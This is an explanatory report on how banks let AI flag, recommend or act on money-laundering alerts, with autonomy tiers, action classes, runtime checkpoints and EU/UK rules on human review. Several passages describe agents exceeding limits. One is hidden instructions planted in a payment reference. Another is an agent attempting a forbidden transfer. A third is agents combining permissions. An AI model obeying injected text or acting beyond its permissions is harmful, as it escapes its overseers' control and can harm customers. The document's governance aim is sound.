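# What AI may flag, recommend and do in compliance monitoring, and when a person must review first

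## How compliance alerts are handled, and what it means for AI to flag, recommend or act

Compliance monitoring is how a financial firm checks whether its customers or staff are breaking rules, for instance by laundering money, trading on inside information or paying someone under sanctions. Software compares payments, trades and messages with patterns that suggest misconduct. Each match produces an alert, a notice that a transaction, message or person may breach a rule and needs a decision. People have traditionally made those decisions, but firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort alerts and recommend how to resolve them, and some also let software carry out the resolution. Each firm therefore has to decide what the AI may do alone and when a person must review first.

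### One alert from start to finish

In an invented case, the owner of a US hardware shop deposits $9,400 in cash into her business account on a Monday, $9,200 on Wednesday, $9,600 on Friday and $9,300 the following Tuesday. Each deposit is too small to trigger a currency transaction report, which a US bank must send the government when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. That threshold still stood in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest*, though the Treasury is considering higher ones, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Splitting up cash to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is illegal wherever the cash came from. But the owner may have an innocent reason, such as an insurance policy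 that covers no more than $10,000 in the till overnight.

Detection comes first. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of US bank supervisors, describes typical filters in its manual. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* gives the examples of cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and smaller sums that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. The shop's $37,500 in nine days fits both. The bank's managers choose these filters, and changes generally need approval from the compliance officer or senior management. A teller who found the deposits odd could also refer them manually.

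The alert then goes to triage, where a junior analyst decides whether it needs a closer look. If it does, an investigator reads what the bank knows about the customer, compares the deposits with earlier months and searches the press. The investigator then writes up a conclusion, which may include a recommendation on whether to report. Someone else decides whether to file. FFIEC expects one person or a committee to have final authority over that decision, which it calls "an inherently subjective judgment".

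That decision is the disposition, which ends work on the alert by closing or escalating it. Here the legal test is the customer's purpose. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, and the bank supervisors jointly explain in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the cash report. So the insurance policy matters a good deal, but a monitoring filter has no access to it. If the committee closes the case, it need not record why; on this point the 2025 answers replace older advice in the examiners' manual.

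If the committee suspects structuring, the bank files a suspicious activity report, which confidentially alerts the authorities to suspected financial crime. It must file within 30 days of a review finding the activity suspicious, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and it must not tell the shop owner. Whether to close her account is a separate decision. FFIEC raises closure when a bank has filed repeated reports on the same customer, and wants senior management and legal staff involved. The bank makes the final decision, even if police ask in writing for an account to stay open.

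### False positives and missed cases

Most alerts never reach a committee. A false positive is an alert on conduct that turns out to be legitimate, and the International Compliance Association, a professional body, cites unnamed industry research that false positives can exceed 90% of alerts in traditional systems. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) gives a second-hand figure above 95% for rule-based systems. The most recent benchmark is in *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* by Sanction Scanner, a software vendor, which attributes to the research firm Everest Group a 2025 finding that 85–90% of alerts are false and that each alert takes 30 to 45 minutes at first review. None of these figures is a primary count, and vendors have a commercial interest, but the figures are broadly similar. A 2025 survey of Nordic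 banks by the consultancy EY also found that false positives remained a problem and that the banks expected more alerts over the next two years.

Better figures exist for the suspicious activity reports that some alerts lead to. FinCEN counted 4.7 million of these reports in fiscal 2024, or 12,870 a day. *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary of the bureau's next annual report by the law firm OlarteMoure, gives 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. If between one in ten and one in twenty alerts led to a report, the 2025 total would imply about 48 to 96 million alerts that year. This estimate is rough because some reports begin with an employee's referral and one report can draw on several alerts.

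Even a well-built system can produce rates this high. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 100,000 customers are structuring deposits. A filter catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 people. About 93% of the bank's 1,079 alerts are then false. A compliance officer would call that 93% the false-positive rate, while a statistician would divide the false alerts by the number of innocent customers and get 1%. Published comparisons do not always specify which rate they use. Nie and colleagues compare a machine-learning system with false positives "below 3%" to rule-based systems above 95%, but the comparison means little unless both figures are shares of alerts.

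A missed case is the opposite error, in which the firm never flags reportable conduct, or flags it and wrongly closes the alert. Missed cases are much harder to count than false positives because, in practice, a false positive is any alert that somebody closed. If the shop owner is in fact banking a drug dealer's takings and an analyst accepts her explanation, the bank's statistics show another false positive and no missed case. Missed cases make investigators' work harder. An official quoted by the IRS, the US tax authority, described cash reports as data that often serves as evidence in proving a crime. When a customer stays under $10,000, that evidence is never created, and the alert may be the only trace left.

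### Rules, scores and agents

"AI" covers tools that would handle the shop's deposits quite differently. A rule is a fixed condition, such as three or more cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 within two weeks. Anyone can see why a rule triggered an alert, but a launderer who learns the thresholds can avoid it by depositing $6,900 at a time.

A statistical score comes from a model fitted to past cases. The model combines many variables (such as the size and timing of deposits, the takings of similar shops, and the age of the account) into a number the firm can use to rank alerts. FFIEC has long recognised "intelligent" systems that compare a customer with a peer group. Scores can pick up patterns that nobody wrote a rule for, but the reasons for a given score are harder to state, and the model repeats the mistakes analysts made in the cases it was fitted to.

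A language-model agent is a program in which a model that reads and writes text can use tools over several steps. Given the shop's alert, an agent could open the customer file, find the insurance policy, check the deposits against card sales and draft either a closing note or the narrative of a suspicious activity report. Nie and colleagues describe a similar research pipeline, which links flagged transactions to the relevant regulations and drafts a justification for a person to review before submission. The firm decides whether the agent also has permission to close the alert or file the report.

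### Flag, recommend, act

Flagging means raising or ranking an alert without proposing how to resolve it. Recommending means proposing a disposition that someone else must adopt, as the human investigator did in the shop's case. Acting means changing something outside the AI's own analysis, such as closing a case, holding a payment, contacting a customer or filing a report. The three differ as follows for the shop's deposits.

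| Point in the process | Flag | Recommend | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | Rank the alert 480th of 500 | Propose closing it, with reasons | Close it |
| Report | Mark the case as similar to past reported ones | Draft a report for the committee | File the report |
| Account | Mark the account for attention | Propose a limit on cash deposits | Impose the limit |

Software does not need advanced AI to act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, considered one bank's plan to file structuring reports from alerts without manual investigation, using software to fill in the form and the narrative. OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019) found the plan consistent with the agency's reporting rule, subject to conditions. The agency reasoned that a series of deposits under the threshold can give an objective reason for suspicion, whereas a person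 might need to judge a departure from a customer's usual activity. The plan covered consumer accounts, so it would not apply to the hardware shop's business account. The 2025 answers did not change the letter.

The boundary between flagging and acting is less firm than it looks in the table, because ranking an alert low can have the same effect as closing it. Suppose 500 alerts arrive each day and analysts get through 400. The shop's alert is ranked 480th, and the next morning new alerts with higher scores go in above it. It stays open, but no one will read it. EY's *Rethinking transaction monitoring for AML* describes backlogs that return after every clean-up, and managers who judge success by how quickly staff close alerts. The 30-day filing deadline offers little protection because it starts only once a review has found the activity suspicious, so an unread alert never triggers it. For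 the review itself, FFIEC asks only for "a reasonable period of time". The OCC did warn in its letter, however, that backlogs could themselves put a bank in breach.

When the system never raises an alert, even less of a record remains. FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose structuring filter reacts only to daily cash above $10,000, which would miss all four of the shop's deposits. An official of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, quoted in ABA Banking Journal (2025), said that, for structuring, staff need not manually review activity that "doesn't pop up on your automated system". Whoever set the threshold has in effect dismissed the shop's case without seeing it. FFIEC puts some limit on this by telling examiners that a bank should not tailor alert volumes solely to the staff it has.

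Ranking alerts is not improper in itself. A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would have firms direct more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* explains, and some form of ranking is the obvious way to do that. But a firm that forbids its AI to close alerts, yet lets it rank some below the point where analysts stop reading, is effectively letting the AI close those alerts.

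### When the person looks

When AI does act, a person can review the action before or after it takes effect. Under prior approval, a person must review and accept the proposed action first. For example, the committee reads the drafted report on the shop before the bank files it. Under review afterwards, a person checks the action once it has taken effect, either in every case or in a sample.

Reviewing every case after the AI acts takes about as much labour as approving each one beforehand, but the AI can act sooner. This suits actions that the firm can reverse, such as closing an alert, which an analyst can reopen the next day. A wrongly imposed account limit is also easy to lift, but by then the shop may have failed to pay a supplier. Reviewing only a sample takes less labour, and the firm can use it to estimate how often the AI errs and decide whether to change the system. But most wrongly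 closed alerts stay closed, along with any evidence of crime in them. If an AI closes 5,000 alerts and 2% of the closures are wrong, a reviewer who rereads 250 closures at random will find about five of the 100 errors.

The plan before the OCC combined these methods. Any alert that involved a customer with an earlier suspicious activity report, or wires to certain high-risk countries around the same time, went to an investigator before filing. The software filed the rest, and staff then reread a subset to see whether the reports had left anything out. That check could improve the reports the bank had filed, but it could not find structuring that had produced no alert. Dutch banks treat automatic filing as a future step. AML Intelligence reported that their association said human oversight would then become "even more critical" because of the potential impact on individuals. Firms that mix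 methods can describe them by autonomy tiers (how much the AI does before a person steps in) and action classes (actions grouped by how hard they are to undo).

### Trading, staff messages and sanctions

Money-laundering alerts usually concern money that has already moved, so a few days' delay in reviewing one is tolerable. Other kinds of monitoring differ in speed and in whom a mistake harms. Trade surveillance looks for manipulation or insider dealing in orders and trades; a miss harms other investors, and a false alert puts a trader under suspicion. AFME's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of 17 firms by the European wholesale banks' trade body, describes one firm that used software to raise such alerts while its risk and control teams decided what to escalate to a surveillance committee. Surveillance of staff communications covers employees' emails, chats and calls, so even a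 correct search intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong, and misreading a joke can damage a career. Sanctions screening is the fastest of these. The software compares the names on a payment with official lists before the money leaves, and a possible match stops the payment until someone clears it. A false match holds up the wages of a person who shares a name with someone on the list; a missed match sends money to a sanctioned party, and the bank may never get it back. Screening software therefore routinely stops a payment before a person reviews it, but most banks would be alarmed if software closed the hardware shop's account before a person had reviewed the decision.

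## How a firm writes down what its AI may do

Suppose a bank adopts a policy that AI "assists analysts with alerts, subject to human oversight". Its engineers cannot tell from that sentence which functions to switch off, and its auditors cannot tell what would count as a breach. For example, "assists" might or might not cover ranking the hardware shop's alert 480th out of 500, or closing the alert if an analyst can reopen it the next day.

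*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a firm write a short profile of each AI agent it runs. Each profile centers on a claim that the agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, within a stated operating domain, for stated classes of action and under stated controls. Mike Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and his colleagues circulated the working draft for comment in September 2026. Its sponsor is MLCommons, a non-profit that develops tests for AI systems.

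The autonomy tier covers how much the agent does alone and who takes over when it cannot continue. The operating domain is the set of products, customers, countries and types of misconduct for which the firm has tested the agent. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a dry motorway may be unsafe in snow. The firm sorts actions into classes by how hard they are to undo, and lists the actions it permits and prohibits. Controls are the safeguards around the agent, such as approval steps, restricted access and logs. In the draft's notation, the boundary of a deployment D is S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where T is the tier, O the domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the controls.

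Each of the four parts can fail a test. The claimed tier fails if the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex. The domain fails if the agent keeps working outside it. The action list fails if the agent's access rights allow anything outside the permitted classes. The controls fail if a documented safeguard is missing from the running system. At the lowest level of assurance, a firm only compiles its own documents and settings. At the next level, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. The weakest part sets the overall level, so thorough tests of the permissions cannot make up for an untested domain.

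A profile covers one agent as one firm has set it up, not a vendor's product. The same software poses different risks when it has read-only access to test data than when it has a live login to the bank's case system.

### Five tiers of autonomy

At T0, the lowest tier, the agent only reads or suggests, and a person does the work. At T1 it helps with single actions, and a person asks for each one. At T2 it works through a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action and sees exactly which account or case it will affect. At T3 it handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a trigger the firm has defined. At T4 nobody approves actions as they happen. Software blocks anything outside the limits, the system puts itself into a safe state if it fails, and a person hears about it afterwards. If a firm has not specified an agent's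 limits or fallback, Hsu and colleagues call the agent unprofiled and expect the firm to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

Their T3 example is a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts with written reasons, but escalates any alert that involves an unknown pattern or a restricted security (one in which the firm limits dealing). Their T4 example is card fraud, where a model has milliseconds to approve or decline a payment. The automatic stop in sanctions screening would probably count as T4 too, although a person decides whether to release the payment.

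A T4 system with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. At T3 the agent hands an unfinished case to somebody who has not been following it, and the draft places the main risk in that handoff. But a safe state is harder to define for alerts than for card payments. A card system can decline the payment, whereas leaving an alert open is safe only if someone then reads it.

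The tier also depends on what reviewers do in practice. If they approve without checking, an agent the bank configured as T2 counts as T3.

### Twelve classes of action

The table below applies the draft's twelve action classes to compliance work and keeps its grades for how hard each is to undo.

| Class | Example in compliance work | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read or retrieve | Open the shop's transaction history | Nothing to undo |
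| 2. Analyse or compute | Compare the deposits with card sales | Nothing to undo |
| 3. Draft for a person | Draft a suspicious activity report | Fully reversible |
| 4. Recommend or route | Propose closing the alert, escalate it or set its priority | Fully reversible |
| 5. Write to internal records | Add a note to the case file | Reversible |
| 6. Commit internally | Close the case | Semi-reversible |
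| 7. Communicate externally | Write to the shop owner | Hard to reverse |
| 8. Transact within bounds | Place a hold on a payment | Partially reversible |
| 9. Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| 10. File with a regulator | File the suspicious activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Give a user permission to close cases | Irreversible, and amplifies risk |
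| 12. Delegate or create agents | Pass credentials to another agent | Amplifies what the agent can do |

It is useful to classify an AI system's actions separately from its autonomy. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged by actions alone, an agent that reads data unsupervised is a lower risk than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The simple software in the OCC's 2019 letter belongs in class 10 because the bank planned to let it file reports. A bank that sorted its systems by how advanced they were would have put it near the bottom of the list.

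Some of the grades fit compliance work badly. The draft grades setting priorities, which is part of class 4, as fully reversible, but ranking an alert low enough can amount to closing it. Closure gets a worse grade, even though reviewers can at least sample closed cases. A bank that adopts the list would do better to put such rankings in class 6 as well.

Reading data may also do more harm than the table suggests, for example when an agent searches employees' chats. To account for this, the draft records six extra entries alongside the tier, including how sensitive the data is, how many people the system affects and what it could do to customers or markets.

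### A simpler scale

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses one scale with four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. In anti-money-laundering work, an agent that assists retrieves evidence, and one that recommends proposes a disposition. An agent that acts with approval closes or escalates the case, and an autonomous one monitors and acts by itself. Han uses the scale to show that a firm needs to retain more evidence as it delegates more authority.

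A board is more likely to remember these four levels than five tiers and twelve classes, but the simpler scale groups together actions with different risks. Closing and escalating share an entry, although a wrong escalation wastes some of an analyst's time and a wrong closure may leave a crime undetected. A bank could sensibly let an agent escalate without approval but require approval for every closure. The twelve classes allow for that, because escalation is in class 4 and closure in class 6. "Act autonomously" also covers both T3 and T4, so it does not record whether a person or the system itself takes over when something goes wrong. The short scale would suit a policy statement, but an engineer setting up access rights needs the longer one.

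### A boundary for an alert-triage agent

Hsu and colleagues fill in all four parts for an agent that triages money-laundering alerts. The agent works at T2, which means it takes an alert from start to finish and recommends a disposition with reasons, but an analyst must approve the disposition before it takes effect. Its domain is retail transaction-monitoring alerts for structuring and rapid movement of funds. It may read case data, query transaction histories, look up policy and guidance, draft a narrative and recommend a disposition. It may not close a case, file a report, notify the customer, contact a third party, freeze an account or share customer data outside the case. The controls are the analyst's approval, read-only access to customer data and a record that preserves the evidence.

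The domain excludes terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell-company structures, and trade-based laundering, in which criminals move money by misstating the price or quantity of goods. It also excludes other countries. The draft also sets floors, which are conditions the agent must meet however good its average performance is. The agent fails if it tries even once to close a case, file a report or contact a customer, or if it invents a single fact in a narrative.

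Before this agent could work on the shop owner's four deposits, the bank would have to decide whether her alert falls within the agent's domain. The deposits look like structuring, but they went into a business account, and "retail" may not include small firms. If the bank tested the agent only on consumer accounts, the alert should go straight to an analyst. A hardware shop has ordinary reasons to deposit cash several times a week and most consumers do not, so those tests would be weak evidence of how well the agent handles the shop's alert.

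Suppose the bank did test the agent on small businesses. The agent compares the $37,500 with earlier months and with card sales, finds the insurance policy in the customer file and recommends closing the alert. An analyst checks the policy and decides whether to close it. If the policy is not on file, the agent cannot phone the owner or her insurer, but it can recommend that an analyst ask them about it. If the evidence suggests suspicious activity, the agent drafts a report narrative, and the bank's committee still decides whether to file the report.

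Suppose the account history also shows most of the cash leaving within a week, to a foreign tool supplier that charges several times the market price. That suggests trade-based laundering, so the agent should detect that it has left its domain and then halt, refuse or escalate, as its profile specifies. The draft calls this boundary detection and distinguishes it from following an escalation rule, such as "escalate any alert with a wire to a listed country". The agent can apply that rule mechanically, but boundary detection requires it to detect an unfamiliar crime without being given a rule for it.

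This is the weakest point in the specification. The bank has defined the domain by type of crime, which is what an investigation is supposed to find out. If the agent misses the inflated prices, it will treat the case as ordinary structuring, accept the insurance policy as an explanation and recommend closure. Nothing in its output will show that it has gone outside its domain. The draft requires boundary detection "above the mandatory threshold" but gives no figure. Fixed triggers like those in the OCC's letter would help. For example, the shop's bank could send an alert to an investigator whenever a large foreign payment follows soon after the deposits.

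The example also has two smaller problems. Its permitted classes stop at 4, so the agent may draft a case note but may not save it to the case file, because saving is a class 5 action. The agent also only reads and suggests, so another bank might reasonably place it at T0 instead of T2. That disagreement would matter because Hsu and colleagues' first measure of success is whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.

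### Why limits belong in access permissions

The bank can stop the triage agent from closing cases by banning it in the agent's instructions or by giving the agent a login without permission to close them. The ban works only if the model follows it every time, even when a document it reads contains hidden instructions to do something else. A launderer could put such instructions in a payment reference. The restricted login prevents the agent from closing cases even if the model ignores the ban.

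OpenAI reportedly shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after tests showed it had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Hsu and colleagues want forbidden actions to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy" on the internal platforms where staff build their own agents. The scale of these platforms helps explain the requirement. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its system. No compliance department could read every agent's instructions, but a platform can limit what all of them can do. The draft also describes a payments agent that a bank has barred from moving funds. When the agent attempts a transfer anyway, control software blocks and logs the attempt.

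Permissions work only if someone checks them. If the triage agent runs under an analyst's login, it can do whatever the analyst can, including close cases. The draft compares written policy with live credentials. If the policy specifies read-only access but the login can also write, the profile records a conflict. Groups of agents also need to be checked as a whole. One agent may retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, so together they can do something none of them could do alone.

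Han also favours limits on actions, because an agent's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision. If a bank cannot trust those reasons, it can require an analyst's approval before any alert closes. That helps only if the analyst examines the deposits as well as the agent's explanation, since the bank cannot trust the explanation alone.

Access rights also cannot stop an agent from misreading the shop's deposits, inventing a fact in a narrative or ranking the alert 480th. The draft lists 55 controls in six layers, some of which address these errors. The bank can require the agent to cite evidence for each statement or leave it out, have a second model check the output, or have people review a sample. For ranking, a simple control would be a deadline for an analyst to open every alert, whatever its score.

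### What voids the boundary, and who owns it

A test result holds only for the system that the firm tested, so Hsu and colleagues attach to each profile a list of changes that void it. A profile is void if the firm adopts a new model or model version that could alter the tested behaviour, adds a tool that lets the agent take more serious actions, removes an important control, or changes how agents delegate work to each other. One such tool would be a connection that lets the agent close cases as well as recommend closure. A move into a new domain also voids the profile, so the shop's bank could not rely on the old tests to extend an agent from consumers to small businesses, or to feed it data from a new country. Lesser changes may need only partial retesting, and some need none. The triage agent's profile lapses after a month even if nothing changes.

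In the payments example, when the vendor ships a new model version, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent, and the bank's governance committee sees the suspension the same day. This could be awkward for alert triage, because analysts would have to take back the agent's queue at short notice, perhaps with fewer staff than before, while new alerts kept arriving. The bank would be tempted to accept the risk formally and leave the agent running.

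A firm may not know that its AI has changed. Han points out that outside providers can update a model while the bank's own settings stay the same, and argues for renewing an agent's authority whenever the system materially changes rather than on a fixed schedule. This only works if the provider has to announce its updates, which a bank would need to require by contract.

Other changes come from outside the system. If the Treasury raised the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, an agent tested on deposits of $9,400 would be looking for structuring at the wrong amounts. The bank's guidance on structuring, which is part of the operating domain, would be out of date even though nobody had altered the agent's model or permissions. Launderers also change their methods without notice. Hsu and colleagues accept that some risk remains between tests.

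Each profile names an accountable owner at the firm, who signs it. A vendor's evidence can support the profile but cannot replace it, because the vendor does not control what access the bank grants. The bank's governance process decides which tiers and action classes are acceptable, and the owner is responsible for keeping each agent within them. The draft does not specify which job the owner should hold. The head of financial-crime operations is an obvious candidate, but that person is often also responsible for the alert backlog and so has a reason to give the agent more freedom. It would be sensible to require someone else's agreement before the agent is allowed to do more.

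The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, set similar expectations about ownership in guidelines issued in October 2026. A firm's inventory of its AI should include the approved ways of using it and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The firm stays accountable even if another company built the software.

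### SAFR and other schemes

The profile is a proposal, not an adopted standard. Hsu and colleagues plan to agree on the vocabulary first and then have institutions fill in profiles for real agents. They may stop if the work costs too much or the results don't help anyone decide. They say it is still an open question which of the profile's measures best predict real incidents. The profile also leaves out fairness, explainability and consumer compliance, so an agent could stay within its boundary and still treat customers unlawfully.

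In July 2026 MAS published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with financial institutions and technology companies. A profile describes the boundary in advance, whereas SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components. The system checks the agent's identity against a register, then retrieves the relevant controls from a rulebook that the firm configures. A "disposition engine" determines whether to deny the action, escalate it, execute it automatically or observe it, and a tamper-evident log records the result. "Disposition" here refers to the proposed action, not to the alert. Fintech News Singapore explains that observing an action means letting it proceed but flagging it for monitoring.

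If an agent tried to close the hardware shop's alert, the checkpoint could send the proposed closure to an analyst for approval, or allow it and flag it for review afterwards. A bank could apply different outcomes to different alerts without changing the agent. It can add the checkpoint to an existing agent through a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems.

Hsu and colleagues call SAFR and the profile two halves of one mechanism, because the profile describes an agent's limits in a form outsiders can inspect and SAFR enforces them at runtime. However, SAFR shares a weakness with access permissions, which is that it is aimed at agents that act, including those that file regulatory reports, and not at agents that only make recommendations. An agent that ranks alerts would probably never reach SAFR's checkpoint, even if its rankings determined which alerts went unread. The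 published use cases cover payments and treasury, wealth management and client engagement, so they offer little evidence about how SAFR would perform on money-laundering alerts.

SAFR is not binding either. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations. The October guidelines do set expectations. These take effect in stages from October 2027, but MAS intends to consult that year on what further guidance is needed for agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which covers every sector, likewise calls for limits and permissions in an agent's design and a clear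 allocation of responsibility.

In November 2026 MAS announced another project, a "Know Your Agent" protocol that would help a financial institution establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* shows that the protocol concerns agents that act for customers. The shop's bank could use it to identify whose software had sent a payment, but would still have to write its own limits for the agent that reviews the alert.

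## Where law and supervisors require a person

The profile and SAFR let a bank decide where a person must step in, but the law limits that choice, mainly for actions that can hurt a customer or an employee, such as refusing someone an account or disciplining a trader. No rule discussed below expressly requires a person to approve closing a money-laundering alert, though a new EU regulation will require this for some closures with side effects. A firm must obey statutes and judgments, but guidance only records how a supervisor reads the law, and a proposal may never take effect.

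### The EU's list of decisions

The most specific list is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), known as the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) lets a bank adopt decisions that result from automated processes, or from processes involving AI, on three conditions. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence, meaning its checks on who customers are and how they use their accounts. The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion. And the following decisions need "meaningful human intervention":

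- to enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship with a customer;
- to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, which is one outside any lasting relationship;
- to increase or decrease the extent of due diligence on a customer.

The condition applies to any process that "involves" AI, so a bank cannot escape it by calling the AI's output a recommendation. It also covers decisions in the customer's favour, so software alone may neither accept nor reject a new customer.

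The regulation does not specify whether the person must intervene before the decision takes effect. Prior approval is the safer reading, because the regulation's stated purpose is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. A bank could argue that reviewing every refusal the next morning achieves the same thing, but the applicant would already have gone without an account for a day.

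### Whether closing an alert is on the list

Suppose the hardware shop is in Lyon and an AI closes the alert on its owner's deposits. On a plain reading, Article 76(5) does not require a person to be involved. The bank has not taken on or refused a customer, and it has not changed how closely it checks the shop. The deposits were not occasional transactions, because the shop already has an account.

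The best argument that closing an alert requires a person rests on the word "maintain". The text refers to a decision "to enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship", which could mean either refusing to maintain a relationship or deciding to maintain one. Closing an alert arguably implies a decision to keep the customer. But the second reading would require a person for nearly every false positive, and legislators who wanted that could have put alerts on the list. The regulation does not apply yet, so there is no case law on the point.

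Closing an alert can still fall under Article 76(5) if it also changes the extent of due diligence. If closing the shop's alert lowers the owner's risk rating, and the lower rating means fewer checks, the software has decreased the extent of due diligence. Suppressing similar alerts on the shop for six months probably does the same, since the regulation treats ongoing monitoring of transactions as a due diligence measure. An agent that responds to the deposits by moving the owner into a stricter category of checks has increased due diligence, so a person must intervene there too. A bank that wants AI to close alerts would therefore do well to separate closure from changes to ratings or monitoring.

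Article 69 requires banks to assess customers' transactions against the facts they hold and, where necessary, to prioritise by urgency and risk. This supports ranking alerts, but not leaving the lowest ones unassessed. The article doesn't require a person to do the assessing, so an AI that reads the shop's file and closes the alert with reasons may comply better than one that ranks the alert 480th, where nobody reads it.

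The regulation makes the compliance officer responsible for transmitting reports of suspicion to the national financial intelligence unit, but it does not expressly require the officer to read each one first. A bank that wanted software to file reports, as the OCC allowed in 2019, would have to argue that the software was transmitting them on the officer's behalf.

Article 71 generally forbids a bank from carrying out a transaction it suspects until it has filed a report, but does not specify a reviewer. A payment by an existing customer is not an occasional transaction, so the list in Article 76(5) does not cover a hold on that payment either.

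Firms that pool information about customers may share what AI has generated only if the process was subject to "adequate human oversight". A bank that receives the information must assess it before using it to make any decision about a customer.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 restricts automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines these as decisions made about a person by technical means without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 applies only if the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may then automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under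 the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention afterwards. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something legislation might authorise.

Article 22 would not cover closing the alert in Lyon, which does the shop owner no harm, but it would cover closing her account if she trades in her own name. If the shop is a company, this is less clear, since the GDPR protects only people. Filing a report is harder to classify, because it may lead to a police investigation but the filing itself changes nothing for her that day.

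Many firms would say that their AI only recommends and an employee decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how the score worked. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions.

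The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender could not give one and the bureau would not have to.

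The closest parallel in compliance monitoring is a vendor that sells risk scores. If a bank's staff close the account of almost every customer who scores above 90, the vendor's score may be a decision under Article 22, even though an employee signs each closure. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a bank whose staff depart from the score in one case out of ten cannot be sure whether the score counts as a decision.

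The judgment applies less clearly when one bank both runs the AI and makes the decision, because there is no second company to disclaim responsibility. The result may well be the same, though. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require oversight to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so an employee who signs whatever the AI recommends does not meet the standard.

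### Britain's newer rules

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU. That version largely prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, according to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework based on safeguards.

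A UK bank may now make most significant decisions about people by automation alone. It must give them information about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards require human review only after the decision, and only if the customer asks. If software froze a sole trader's account, the trader could insist that a person look at the case, but nobody would have to look at it before the freeze.

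The first of two restrictions that matter for compliance teams concerns special category data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. A bank may not base a significant decision on such data by automation alone unless the customer has explicitly consented, or the decision meets a public-interest test and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Payments to a clinic or a mosque can reveal such data. Allegations of crime are also sensitive, but this restriction does not cover them because they belong to a different legal category.

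Second, a firm may not take significant decisions by automation alone if its legal basis for using personal data is a "recognised legitimate interest". The 2025 Act created a list of these interests, which are purposes for which a firm may use personal data without weighing the effect on the people concerned. Preventing and detecting crime is on the list, so it looks like a natural legal basis for monitoring customers. But a bank that wants software to freeze accounts on its own must find another basis, such as a legal obligation.

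Parliament gave police and other law-enforcement bodies an exemption that banks lack under these provisions. They can act on a decision and withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation, but a person must then reconsider every such decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

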